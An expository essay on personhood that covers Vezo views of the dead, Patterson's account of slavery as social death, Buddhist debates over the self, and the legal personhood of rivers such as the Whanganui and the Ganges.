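Across both stories, people said on average that about 6.2 of the seven bodily functions had stopped at death, but only 4.8 of the mental ones. Adults credited the dead with more mental life than children did.

A second study asked 34 younger children about a dead man and a dead bird, without mentioning tombs. Seven-year-olds said that most functions had stopped and did not distinguish between bodily and mental ones. Five-year-olds answered at chance, though Astuti and Harris warn that Vezo children of that age are very shy with adult questioners. If people started with an intuition that minds survive death and lost it as they learned biology, children should credit the dead with more than adults do. These results suggest the opposite. Vezo children seem to learn first that death ends bodily and mental functions, then come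 to credit the dead with more as they grow up around the rites.

### Which answer gives the concept

The Vezo's belief in ancestors also affects unprompted reactions, as when a woman wakes frightened from a dream about her dead mother. This is evidence against taking the corpse answers as what the Vezo really think and the tomb answers as doctrine. Astuti and Harris partly lean toward that reading, since they predict that if people had to answer in a hurry and one view came more easily, it would be that death ends everything. Their study didn't test this prediction, because it put nobody under time pressure.

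Astuti and Harris suggest asking when people use each view rather than which one they hold. The experiment does not show anyone switching between views, because each listener heard only one story, but their account of Vezo funerals does. The people who wash a dead woman's body use cold water and tug hard at her tangled hair, because she can't feel anything. Before they nail down the coffin, they stand her children in front of it and tell them never to say her name again, as if she might hear and come back.

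The Vezo's understanding of taboos makes it hard to say that they believe in ancestors only in some settings. They think someone who breaks a taboo can fall ill even if he was not thinking about the dead at the time. The belief is about beings who always keep watch, even though people rely on the belief only sometimes. People could hold it and still forget about the ancestors for a while, but many who heard the corpse story went further and denied that Rampy knew or remembered anything.

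The stories differ in more than setting, since Rampy has only just died, while Rapeto has many descendants and a finished tomb. Someone with a single, consistent view might therefore think that Rapeto is an ancestor and Rampy is not yet one. The warning to the children counts against this explanation, because the Vezo give it before the burial. An experimenter could test it by telling both stories about the same man.

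Answers to Astuti and Harris's two stories show only what people think a dead man can do. Whether he is still a person in the community depends on what the living owe him, which the questions did not cover. Of the adults who heard the story about Rapeto's tomb, 17% said that everything in him had stopped. Astuti and Harris do not report whether these adults repair tombs and keep the taboos like their neighbours. If they do, a Vezo ancestor can have claims on people who doubt that he has a mind.

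## Slavery and social death

Slaveholders treated living people as if they were dead to their own kin, nearly the reverse of the Tallensi and Vezo practice of continuing to treat some of the dead as family. An enslaved man could lose his standing while his parents were still looking for him, whereas an ancestor loses his when he is forgotten.

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". He used "natal alienation" to mean the loss of all recognised ties to parents, ancestors and descendants. Social death is the resulting condition, in which a slave has no socially recognised existence outside the master's power.

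### Violence, kinship and honour

Patterson argued that slavery always began, in fact or in theory, as a substitute for death. A victor spared a captive, a court spared a criminal, or a household fed someone who would have starved, and the master gained a claim on that person's life. The reprieve lasted only as long as the slave obeyed. He knew of no slaveholding society whose masters thought they could do without the whip.

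Natal alienation explains why slavery passed to children. In many societies a master had as much control over people working off a debt as over slaves. He could sell them, and they usually served for life because their work paid only the interest. Yet their children almost never inherited the condition, because the children still had kin who could claim them. Nobody recognised the claims of a slave's kin, so the master took the child.

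Slaves formed couples and loved their children, but masters did not have to respect these ties. Peter Clifton, a former slave from South Carolina, remembered that men constantly feared a master would sell them away from their wives and children.

Dishonour was general because a slave had no public standing to defend, whereas a free man could answer an insult. Another former slave, a Mr Reed, recalled that his sister broke a clock and their master tied her up in the yard and whipped her. Their parents and all the children stood there, unable to help her.

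Most of Patterson's discussion concerns societies where slavery was important, such as Rome, Korea and the American South. To generalise further, he added the slaveholding societies in the anthropologist George Murdock's sample of 186 cultures from around the world. He thought societies where slavery was a minor institution mattered because they were more common. Studying only those where it was important, he argued, would give a distorted picture, just as a biologist would get a distorted picture of viruses by studying them only in patients with chronic pneumonia.

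Patterson's survey is very wide, but his definition of slavery also draws on a division of power he had already made, into force, cultural authority and psychological influence. He matched one element of slavery to each. He worked mainly from other scholars' accounts, many of which describe slaves from the masters' point of view.

Slaveholders explained slaves' exclusion from society in different ways. Many thought of a slave as a foreign enemy living among them. The Ashanti used the same word for slaves and for foreigners from the north, and the Bella Coola of British Columbia said that no slaves came to earth with the first people. The Chinese thought of a slave as a criminal who had lost his place in society, and officials gave enslaved prisoners of war the same status. Russian slaveholders, whose slaves were mostly fellow Russians, invented noble foreign ancestors for themselves.

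### Olaudah Equiano's names

Equiano's autobiography, *The Interesting Narrative* (1789), describes his enslavement and how he became free. He wrote that kidnappers took him and his sister from their home in West Africa when he was about eleven, and soon separated them. After several sales, a wealthy widow bought him. Her household washed and perfumed him, and he ate with her son, who would not start eating before him because Equiano was older. After about two months he began to think she would adopt him. Then one morning people woke him and hurried him away towards the coast.

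Patterson lists rituals that masters all over the world used to mark a slave's break with the past, including new names, clothes, hairstyles and marks on the body. Equiano was called Michael by sailors and Jacob in Virginia. Michael Pascal, a naval officer who bought him there, renamed him Gustavus Vassa, after a Swedish king. Equiano asked to keep the name Jacob, and Pascal hit him until he answered to the new one.

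In 1762 Pascal sold Equiano to another captain. Equiano protested that he had served Pascal for years, that Pascal had kept his wages, and that as a baptised man he could not lawfully be sold. The new captain told him he talked too much English.

Equiano's last owner, Robert King, a merchant on Montserrat, agreed to free him for the price King had paid. Equiano saved the money by trading in small goods and bought himself in July 1766. In the manumission document, King gave up all "right, title, dominion, sovereignty, and property" in him, and people began to call Equiano a freeman. But manumission did not reunite him with his kin, and he went on using the name Vassa. In Savannah soon afterwards, he beat a slave who had insulted and struck him. The slave's master threatened to have Equiano flogged round the town, and Equiano had to hide.

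Equiano's biographer Vincent Carretta found two records that give his birthplace as Carolina, so the African chapters may draw on other people's memories. His birthplace does not affect his account of the years with Pascal and King.

The Romans regularly made freed slaves citizens, which Patterson calls extraordinary. Under Roman law, a citizen captured by an enemy lost all his claims as a citizen, but he recovered nearly all of them if he escaped and came home. Only his standing changed, and he remained the same human being and the same self.

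### Kopytoff and Miers on outsiders joining a lineage

In a 1977 essay, Igor Kopytoff and the historian Suzanne Miers described African slavery as "an institution of marginality". As Penningroth summarises their view, slaves were dishonoured outsiders who had no kin and could easily be bought and sold. Over time they or their descendants became less marginal as the dominant society absorbed them, notably through kinship.

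Some of Patterson's own evidence supports them, including the Ashanti proverb "If you have not a master, a beast will catch you." Where everyone depended on somebody, a slave's trouble was that he depended on only one person. He escaped this by gaining more ties, whereas an American slave hoped to escape his master altogether. Patterson also found that most premodern slaveholding societies prohibited the sale of slaves beyond the second generation.

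The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A lineage could absorb a slave's children because no other lineage had a recognised claim to them, so absorption depended on natal alienation. The accounts differ mainly over the word "permanent" in Patterson's definition. Absorption might take generations, and a woman who died before it was complete remained an outsider until her death. It could also stop at any time, as Equiano learned in the widow's household.

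Absorption into a kin group did not always remove the stigma of slavery. The Memory Bank's *Between slavery and emancipation in West Africa* reports that slaves there joined kin groups in many ways, but that people commonly attached a slur to unfree descent. James Vaughan found that slaves among the Margi of Nigeria took a full part in the society's work, and some had wealth or political positions, but all of them remained halfway between members and outsiders.

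### A funeral on the *Hudibras*

In 1786 a woman died aboard the *Hudibras*, a slave ship taking captives to Grenada. William Butterworth, a young sailor, did not record her name, but he called her the "soul of sociality" among the women. She used to kneel on the deck and sing to them while they sat around her in rings, the youngest girls closest. When she died, they mourned loudly and spoke softly to her body, asking her to remember them to their friends in "the other country".

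The crew sent them below before they had finished. The women feared that the sailors would eat her, and they protested so fiercely that the captain let several of them watch the crew lower her into the sea.

The historian Vincent Brown begins *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* (2009) with this funeral. He argues that scholars have too often mistaken Patterson's account of what slaveholders believed for a description of how slaves lived. He sees social death as a threat that enslaved people constantly struggled against by mourning, forming families and keeping up ties with their ancestors. He finds the same concern with ancestors in Haiti's 1804 Declaration of Independence, which warned former slaves that their fathers' bones would reject theirs if they did not avenge the dead.

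Michael Craton, who studied slave revolts in the Caribbean, had already raised similar objections. He asked why both slaves and masters recognised differences of rank among slaves if slaves had no honour, and how slaves could revolt so often if masters dominated them so completely.

Patterson had acknowledged that slaves had strong ties with one another, and he thought they cherished their kin all the more because nobody recognised these ties. He claimed only that masters never treated them as legitimate or binding. This answers the evidence about families well, but it is a weaker answer to Craton's point about rank, because masters, too, accepted differences of rank.

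Butterworth published his account 36 years later and may not have understood what the women said, so their exact words are doubtful. Their protest is more credible because he could see it. The protest suggests that whether someone is socially dead, in Patterson's sense, depends on who is judging. The other captives still treated the woman as a person after she died. They felt they had duties towards her and gave her a message to carry. The crew were ready to drop her overboard like cargo, and the captain gave way because he feared an insurrection.

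### Property that could commit crimes

Roman lawyers classed a slave as a *res*, a thing, but Patterson denies that being property is what makes someone a slave. Until 1975 American baseball clubs could sell players against their will, though they had bought only a claim on a player's work, and he kept his family, his reputation and his other relationships.

Courts in slaveholding societies also punished slaves for crimes, which treated them as responsible persons even though they were property. Many scholars have seen a contradiction in this. Orlando Patterson calls it irrelevant, because he knows of no legal code that tried to treat slaves as anything other than persons. He thinks historians have mistaken jurists' theories for what courts did. According to The Point, the historian David Brion Davis spent most of his career studying how treating a person as property became enough of a moral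 issue for people to demand an end to slavery.

A 1661 act of Virginia's assembly illustrates his point. White servants who ran away had to make up the lost time by serving longer. The act described Black runaways as "incapable of making satisfaction" in this way, since they already served for life. The legislators evidently thought that a runaway slave had done wrong and owed something for it, which nobody thinks of a runaway horse.

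In 1829 Thomas Ruffin, a judge in North Carolina, ruled that a man who had hired a slave and deliberately wounded her had committed no crime. A person has both claims and duties, but slaves in such courts had the duties and hardly any of the claims. So the fact that courts punished slaves for crimes does not show that they had a person's full standing, and they were not things even though the law classed them as property.

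Some legal systems gave slaves more claims than others. Brown notes that Spanish and Portuguese law recognised slaves as religious persons, and historians have studied the claims that slaves in Cuba made under Spanish law. These laws granted standing piece by piece, as did the later laws that made rivers legal persons, so social death in law was a matter of degree.

### Whether masters saw slaves as human

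Slaveholders often described slaves as less than human, although people who blame someone for running away seem to regard him as a human being. Patterson reports that people on the Indonesian island of Nias viewed slaves as almost on a par with animals. In 1300 a Korean king rejected a plan to reform slavery partly because, he said, slaves were of a different race.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks people can mean such statements literally. In *Less Than Human* (2011), he describes dehumanisation as the belief that someone looks human but has a subhuman essence. On his account, this belief removes the reluctance most people feel to kill or torment a fellow human being.

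The Cherokee, before they adopted plantation slavery from white Americans, seem to fit Patterson's description closely. In his retelling of the historian Theda Perdue's account, they thought slaves had a human shape but no human essence, and saw them as anomalies like the bear, which has four feet but can stand up like a man. Being human meant belonging to a clan. A captive had no clan, so the Cherokee could deny that he was human without thinking him stupid or unfeeling.

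The philosopher Kate Manne argues in *Down Girl* (2017) that people who are cruel often recognize that their victims are human. People who see someone as human see a possible friend, but also a possible rival, traitor or upstart, and they can be very cruel to those they think have forgotten their place. The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar argument in the *New Yorker* the same year. People try to humiliate only those they think can feel shame, and take revenge only on those they think can deserve it.

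Ruffin's judgement is strong evidence for Manne and Bloom. He asked how anyone could persuade a slave that he worked out of natural duty or for his own happiness, when even the most stupid slave "must feel and know" that this was false. He concluded that since no argument would work, the master's power had to be absolute. This reasoning depends on slaves fully understanding their situation. It shows that someone could defend absolute mastery without relying on the idea that slaves were subhuman, though it doesn't prove how an angry overseer thought, since Ruffin was writing as a judge explaining a ruling.

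Smith later answered in *Making Monsters* (2021) that people can see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time, and that the contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous. This could explain why a slaveholder compared slaves with animals and also resented their insolence. But it makes the theory hard to test, because insults then count as evidence that he saw them as subhuman, and blame as evidence that he saw them as human.

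Slaveholders' domestic habits are also hard to reconcile with a belief that slaves were a different kind of creature. In Korea, ordinary people avoided the *paekchŏng*, a hereditary outcaste group they considered polluting, and would not marry or sleep with them. They did not avoid slaves in this way, and sexual relations between free men and slave women were common. Such relations did not imply respect, since a slave woman could seldom refuse.

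Patterson's study of slavery includes people whose abilities nobody doubted. The Janissaries, slave soldiers of the Ottoman sultan, could rise very high in his service. The seventeenth-century English writer Paul Rycaut described them as men the sultan could "raise without Envy and destroy without Danger", because they had no family to resent their fall. The sultan could trust a Janissary's judgement completely and still owe him nothing. Where the law gives newborns full standing, they are in the opposite position, because they have that standing before anyone expects them to reason.

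## The Buddhist denial of a self

Buddhist philosophers deny that anyone has a lasting, unchanging self. Yet Buddhists call one another by name, ordain monks and hold murderers responsible. For more than a thousand years, Indian Buddhists disagreed about how to reconcile these practices with the denial of a self.

### No owner behind the five aggregates

The Buddha taught in northern India around the fifth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, he and other religious seekers of his time believed that living beings are repeatedly reborn, that good and bad actions (karma) affect what happens to them later, and that people stay in this cycle because they don't know what they really are. Hindu sages generally held that each person is really an *atman*, an unchanging self. The Buddha thought the ignorance lay in believing in an "I" and a "mine" at all.

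The Buddha analysed a human being into five kinds of thing, which Buddhists call the aggregates. When a woman eats a mango, her body belongs to the first aggregate, material form, and her pleasure to the second, feeling. The third, ideation, is the mental labelling by which she recognises the fruit as a mango. The fourth, mental forces, covers intentions and habits, such as her urge to take another bite. The fifth is consciousness, here her awareness of the taste. According to the doctrine of no-self, none of these is a self, and nothing separate from them owns them.

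The Buddha's best-known argument against a self assumes that a self would have to be permanent. It would have to last through several lives at least, because it was supposed to explain how the being who is reborn is the same as the one who died. But a body lasts for only one life, and a feeling or thought is over almost at once, so none of the five aggregates can be a self.

The conclusion that there is no self follows only if a human being consists of nothing beyond the parts the Buddha examined. He did not state this premise, and some modern scholars think he left room for a self beyond all experience. But he ridiculed belief in things nobody can observe, comparing people who believe in an unseen seer behind their perceptions to a man who longs for the most beautiful woman in the world just because she must exist somewhere. Later Indian philosophers, both Buddhist and Hindu, took him to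 have denied the self outright. Because his followers passed on his teachings by word of mouth for centuries before writing them down, we know their view better than his.

A second argument is about control. The Buddha argued that if people had a self, they could never want to change it, but they can want to change any of the five aggregates, for example when they wish a pain would stop. This argument is weaker than the first, because a self could be in charge of a person without having complete control over itself.

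### The king's chariot

The most famous defence of the doctrine is in *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between the monk Nagasena and a king of Bactria whom historians usually identify with the Greek ruler Menander. When the king asks his name, Nagasena gives it but says it is only a term in common use and does not refer to any permanent individual.

Milinda objects that in that case nobody receives the robes and food that people give to monks, nobody meditates, and nobody steals or lies. He adds that killing Nagasena would not be murder. He then asks whether "Nagasena" refers to the hair, nails, teeth, bones or any other part of the body, to any one of the five aggregates, to all five together, or to something apart from them. Nagasena says no each time. The king concludes that "Nagasena" is an empty sound and that the monk has lied.

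Nagasena asks how the king travelled to the meeting, and Milinda says he came in a chariot. The monk asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, the yoke or the spokes, whether it is all the parts together, and whether it is anything apart from them. The king says no each time. Nagasena then concludes, as the king had about him, that the chariot is an empty sound and Milinda has lied.

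Milinda defends himself by saying that "chariot" is the common name for something that has all these parts. Nagasena agrees and says that his own name works the same way, because he has the parts of a body and the five aggregates.

Both men deny that the thing is all its parts together, but accept that it gets its name because it has them. These answers are consistent if the arrangement of the parts matters, since wheels, a pole and an axle lying in a yard are not a chariot until somebody fits them together. The comparison also suggests an answer to the question about murder, which Nagasena never directly addresses. The king really did arrive in a chariot, though it was nothing beyond its parts, and likewise a man who killed Nagasena really would be a murderer.

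*The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha* (Anālayo, 2021) compares the Pali text, which the usual English translation follows, with a Chinese version. Anālayo found that the Pali debate grew over time and that the additions partly obscure how the exchange works, so some of its steps may be later than the original argument.

In *Persons Keeping Their Karma Together*, Carpenter (2016) imagines a better reply for Milinda, who gives in rather quickly. People treat a pole and wheels as one thing because they want to travel, so a chariot's unity comes from its users' purposes. But nobody's purposes made a small boy grow into the monk Nagasena. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why these particular aggregates belong together, and any explanation that appeals to purposes seems to require a person who has those purposes.

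### Two kinds of truth

Later Buddhists explained how they could still speak of Nagasena by distinguishing two kinds of truth. *Vasubandhu on the First Person* (Das 2023) describes how Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century AD, drew the distinction. On his account, a thing exists only conventionally if we can no longer think of it as that thing after breaking it up or mentally removing its qualities. A broken pot is no longer a pot. Half a cup of water is still water, but if we imagine it without its look and wetness, nothing is left to call water. A thing that passes both tests exists ultimately. Vasubandhu thought that only very simple, momentary things pass, such as an instance of colour or a moment of pain.

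Conventional truth is still truth. Vasubandhu wrote that people who say a pot exists "have in fact spoken the truth". Their statement is useful because it indirectly reflects how the simpler things that make up the pot are arranged. In this sense it is also true that persons exist and live for many years.

Thinking in terms of persons also reduces suffering. A smoker has a reason to stop if he sees the sick man he may become as himself. But someone who takes this useful convention too seriously begins to cling to the "I" and to dread losing it. Buddhists therefore want people to keep the convention without mistaking it for a description of what ultimately exists.

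### The schools that kept the person

Some Buddhists thought this account left out something real. The Pudgalavada ("doctrine of the person") was a group of five schools, the oldest of which arose about two centuries after the Buddha's death. Figures from Xuanzang, a Chinese monk who travelled in India in the seventh century, imply that about a quarter of the Buddhist monks there belonged to a single one of these schools, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy*. The tradition ended when Buddhism died out in India. Only two of its surviving texts discuss the self, both in poor Chinese translations, so much of what we know comes from its opponents.

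The Pudgalavadins held that the person is real but is neither the same as the five aggregates nor different from them. They compared the person to a fire and the aggregates to its fuel. A wood fire is not the wood, but it can't burn without fuel. It also isn't an arrangement of logs, so on their view a person is not put together from parts as a chariot is.

They also appealed to the Buddha's words. In one discourse he calls the aggregates a burden and the person its bearer, which most naturally means the two are distinct. He also said he had been particular people in earlier lives, although nothing of their bodies or feelings remained. And he taught monks to wish that all living beings might be happy, which seems to require that such beings exist.

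Their opponents replied that the Buddha was speaking conventionally in all these cases. This answer is reasonable for past lives and good wishes, but it fits the discourse on the burden less well.

The Pudgalavadins also made an argument about killing. Slaughtering a living ox is killing and has bad consequences for the killer, but smashing a clay ox is not killing. If a living ox is also just an arrangement of elements, it is hard to see why the two acts differ. The elements last only a moment anyway, so the killer destroys only the arrangement, which the other schools said was not ultimately real. Those schools could answer that the killer prevents further feelings and intentions from arising, whereas a clay ox would never have had any. That would explain why killing does harm, but not why the ox is the one harmed.

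Vasubandhu devoted a chapter of his main work to refuting the Pudgalavadins. He argued that if the person is a real thing with its own nature, it must be different from the aggregates, and its defenders need to say what causes it. If "person" is only a name for the aggregates, they already agree with him. The Pudgalavadins' comparison with fire was meant to show that there is a third possibility.

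Vasubandhu thought that anything real can be perceived or inferred. Nobody perceives the sense of sight, for example, but we can infer it because blind people lack something that others have. When people look inward, they find feelings and thoughts but no self that has them, and Vasubandhu knew of nothing that only a self could explain. He concluded that a person exists the way a heap or a stream does.

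To complete his argument, Vasubandhu had to show that a stream of aggregates can do what people expect of a self, including being what "I" refers to. He pointed out that people say "I am thin" or "I am old", which are facts about a body. Das objects that such statements may not be literal, since someone who says "I am parked out the back" does not think she is a car. Vasubandhu also argued that "I" refers to whatever people love when they love themselves, which he took to be the aggregates. Das replies that a Hindu philosopher would say it is the lasting self, so the argument assumes what it should prove. These objections weaken Vasubandhu's account of the word "I", but they are not evidence that the person is real, as the Pudgalavadins claimed.

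### Whether any persons are left

The philosopher Mark Siderits, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy*, explains that Buddhists use "self" to mean whatever is the essence of a human being's body and mind, and "person" to mean the body and mind as a whole. They can therefore deny that there are selves without denying that there are persons. On his reading, Vasubandhu's view is close to that of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that persons exist only in the way nations do. France, for example, exists, but it is nothing more than its land, its people and what they do.

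Monima Chadha disagrees with Siderits, arguing that Vasubandhu should be read as rejecting persons as well as selves, because persons play the role selves were supposed to play. A monk who stopped clinging to his self but clung just as hard to his person would be no closer to liberation, so persons, unlike chariots, are harmful fictions.

Candrakirti, a Buddhist philosopher of the Madhyamaka school, held that "I" does not refer to anything. On his view, a speaker who says "I am in pain" is claiming the pain, much as someone might claim an object by calling out "mine!"

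In *Selfless Persons* (1982), Steven Collins, a historian of Buddhism, compared the Theravada denial of self to a taboo on a word. The taboo applies when monks analyse the mind in technical terms, but it doesn't stop anyone from saying "I" and "mine" in everyday life.

The discourse on the burden supports Siderits and Collins on this point. It describes the person who bears the burden as someone with a name, a family, a livelihood, pleasures and pains, and a certain length of life, which is close to the sense of a person as a participant in social life. Buddhists who accept the discourse would agree with their neighbours about who in the village is a person, but would explain differently what a person is. They therefore have a rival conception of persons, but they deny outright that there is a lasting self. Their conception also differs from that of the dividual, whose parts come from other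 persons, since parts such as pains and intentions are not given by others.

Chadha's argument is stronger as advice to monks. Someone who aims to end all attachment can reasonably ask whether it is safe to think of himself as a person at all.

### Monks who fear losing a self they deny

Buddhist teachers say that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self, and that giving up this belief should also make them more generous. Parfit, too, thought that his view should change people's attitudes to death and to others. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested these predictions with Tibetan monks and nuns from monasteries in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans.

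The researchers first asked 520 people, including 60 monastics, how much their personality, values and goals would stay the same over a week, a year and five years. People answered on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they had a core self that never changes.

They then gave a questionnaire about fear of death to a larger group, including 300 monastics. Four items were about the destruction of the self or the personality, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning the most fear.

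In another task, which 240 monastics took, participants imagined that they would die in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine that could give them six more months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. Across ten versions of the question, the stranger's gain ranged from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Future similarity (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
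|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | no data |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | no data |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |

The monastics denied a lasting self most strongly, but they also feared losing it most and were the least willing to give up the medicine. Their fear scores on the whole questionnaire, which also covered worries about family and punishment after death, were no higher than those of most other groups. The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer. The scholars' answers averaged 2.23 on fear of losing the self, far below the monastics' 5.74.

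The monastics' answers about the self seem to repeat doctrine. All of them said they would be completely different in five years, although the question was about ordinary traits such as likes and dislikes, which a Buddhist can admit often last. Nearly all (95%) also ticked a statement that they took comfort in there being no self that stays the same. But so did 67% of the Hindus, despite their strong belief in a core self, so ticking it may not show much about what someone believes.

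Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to have happened to them, however much they have changed since. Even Milarepa, a revered Tibetan saint, describes his overwhelming grief at finding his mother's bones in a way that suggests he still felt it had happened to him. The researchers suggest that training may weaken the idea of a self that passes from one life to the next without weakening the sense of being the same person within this life. To such a monk, death would mean the end of the only self he feels he has.

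The monastics believed in an afterlife as strongly as the other religious groups did. That fits the explanation if they expect another life to follow but don't expect to live it themselves. Spiro's Burmese villagers did expect to live their next lives themselves.

The fear may also be partly a religious practice. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan practices at the time of death, describes people who fear death because they understand it well and use that fear to weaken their attachments. But if monks were supposed to show this fear on the questionnaire, it is hard to see why the scholars said that a good Buddhist would score so low.

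The monastics might have misread the scale. On the fear questionnaire, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", while on the questions about a core self, 7 meant strong agreement. The researchers reversed the fear scores before analysing them. If the monastics had misread the direction, their real average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. Nothing in the study suggests that they did, and they also showed unusual concern for their own survival in the medicine task, which did not use this scale.

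Nichols and colleagues also consider whether the monastics' answers in the medicine task reflect greater honesty, or a belief that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. They see no good reason to think that the other groups were less honest, and they suggest testing the second explanation by making the stranger a Buddhist.

Buddhist philosophers have their own explanation. They distinguish between an innate sense of self and a belief in the self that people learn from philosophy or religion. They think reasoning can remove the learned belief, but only long meditation can remove the innate sense. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so these philosophers could accept all the results. It would be a more serious problem for their view if long-term meditators were just as afraid of losing the self.

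## Rivers and forests as legal persons

Vasubandhu thought persons exist only by useful convention. Lawyers openly create legal persons this way, and over the past two decades legislators and judges have extended legal rights to rivers, lakes and forests. *Creating Synergies between International Law and Rights of Nature* cites a 2022 survey that mapped over 400 such initiatives in 39 countries. The count depends on what is included, and *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions* gives 353 up to August 2023, including laws of Indigenous peoples whose authority no state recognises, but not protests or party platforms.

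These laws might record a widespread belief that rivers are persons, or lawyers might have found one convenient form for very different beliefs.

### How a company holds rights without a mind

In 1892 the bootmaker Aron Salomon sold his London business to a company in which he owned nearly all the shares and his wife and five children held one each. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was Salomon under another name, so he should pay its debts. In 1896 the House of Lords held that the company was a separate person and owed the money itself, although nobody thought it had a mind.

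A company can be a legal person because the law settles who may act for it, lets it own property and enforces its claims. Newborn babies can't instruct a lawyer, so a guardian acts for them. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone argued in *Should Trees Have Standing?* that courts could treat natural objects the same way, by appointing guardians for them.

Manjeri Subin Sunder Raj, an Indian law professor, writes in Down To Earth that a legal person must be able to go to court, the court must count the harm done to it, and the remedy must benefit it. Suppose a factory poisons a river. A fisherman can sue for his lost catch, but if he settles for a payment, the river stays poisoned. If the river is a legal person, its guardian can sue for the damage to the river and spend the money on cleaning it.

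### The Whanganui River

The Māori tribes, or iwi, of the Whanganui River spent more than a century trying to regain authority over it. *Rivers as Ancestors and Other Realities* (Salmond, 2017) describes the claim they brought in 1990. Their lawyers argued that the river was one of the possessions the British Crown had guaranteed to Māori in the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. The Crown replied that nobody can own running water. In 1999 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty, found that the tribes had held the equivalent of ownership, though one member dissented.

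Toni Waho, a Whanganui elder, spoke of guardianship and *mana* (authority) and did not think ownership was the issue. Making the river a person offered a way around the dispute over ownership, because the government could keep denying that anyone owned the water while the tribes gained recognition that the river was more than a resource.

The two sides signed a settlement in 2014, and the New Zealand Parliament made it law through the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Act defines Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including the tributaries, lakes, wetlands and riverbed, with all its physical and metaphysical elements. One of the four values in the Act is a Whanganui saying, "I am the River and the River is me".

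Te Awa Tupua has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". An office called Te Pou Tupua exercises them as the river's "human face". It consists of two people, one nominated by the iwi and one by a government minister on behalf of the Crown. They must act in the river's interests and are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

The Crown's parts of the riverbed now belong to Te Awa Tupua. Te Pou Tupua generally acts as the landowner, but it can't sell or mortgage the bed. Its consent may be necessary for using the bed, but not for taking, damming or diverting the water, or for discharging waste into it. A farmer may therefore need Te Pou Tupua's consent to fix a jetty to the bed, but not to pump water onto his fields. The council deciding on the pump may still treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party.

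The Act also preserves private property rights and existing permits. Officials whose decisions affect the river must take its status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. These limits matter because a hydroelectric scheme diverts water from the headwaters. Māori regard the head as the most sacred part of a person, and National Geographic's *Wanganui river and the Maori people who live nearby* calls the diversion an "aquatic decapitation". Genesis Energy, which runs the scheme, appoints one of up to 17 members of the river's strategy group.

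The Act treats the river and the two people appointed as its human face as the same person for tax purposes. Nobody in the tribes thinks that the river, their ancestor, and the two appointees are one being, so at least this part of the Act is a bookkeeping device.

Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral student at Yale, spent five months in Whanganui studying the Act's effects and interviewed about 40 people, including tribal leaders, farmers, councillors and foresters. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* reports his preliminary view that the most important change so far is a slow shift in how people relate to the river. Some officials are reconsidering what they owe it, and some farmers of European descent are rethinking how they use land and water, not always willingly. These findings are based on people's accounts, without measurements of the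 water or a comparison with another river.

Even if Sindoni is right, the river's personhood may not be the cause. *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (2024) argues that the central place the Act gives Māori law, the new institutions it creates, and its transfer of authority to subtribes and communities matter more than personhood. Parliament could have provided all three without declaring the river a person.

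### Ecuador's constitution and Colombia's Atrato River

Ecuador gave rights to nature as a whole in its 2008 constitution, which voters approved in a referendum. Article 71 gives nature, "or Pacha Mama" (the Andean earth mother), a right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its cycles. Article 72 adds a right to restoration. Anyone can ask the authorities to enforce these rights, and the constitution appoints no guardian.

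In 2011 two foreign residents of Ecuador won a case on behalf of the Vilcabamba River after a road-widening project dumped rubble in it. Ten years later the Constitutional Court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest. Neither case required the judges to decide whether the river or forest had a mind, or whether the people suing thought of it as their mother.

In Colombia, Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities complained that the state had failed to stop illegal mining from poisoning the Atrato River. The Constitutional Court agreed in judgment T-622 of 2016. It recognised the river, its basin and its tributaries as a holder of rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. It also told the government to appoint a guardian to act alongside one chosen by the communities.

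The Colombian judges relied on what they called biocultural rights, the rights of communities to look after their territories according to their own customs. The river's rights thus depended on its importance to people who already had rights, including rights to health, water and food. The court did not have to find that the communities regarded the river as a person.

### Indian rivers as goddesses

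Indian courts had recognised nonhuman persons long before anyone proposed rights for rivers. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, held that a Hindu idol can sue and be sued. As a legal person, a deity can own temple land that human managers look after.

On 20 March 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, two judges of the Uttarakhand High Court in northern India declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries living entities with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person (*Mohd. Salim v State of Uttarakhand*, 2017). The judges cited the cases on idols, according to InforMEA's summary, *Mohd Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017). They treated the rivers as minors and made three officials their custodians. Later the same month, the court gave legal personhood to the Gangotri and Yamunotri glaciers.

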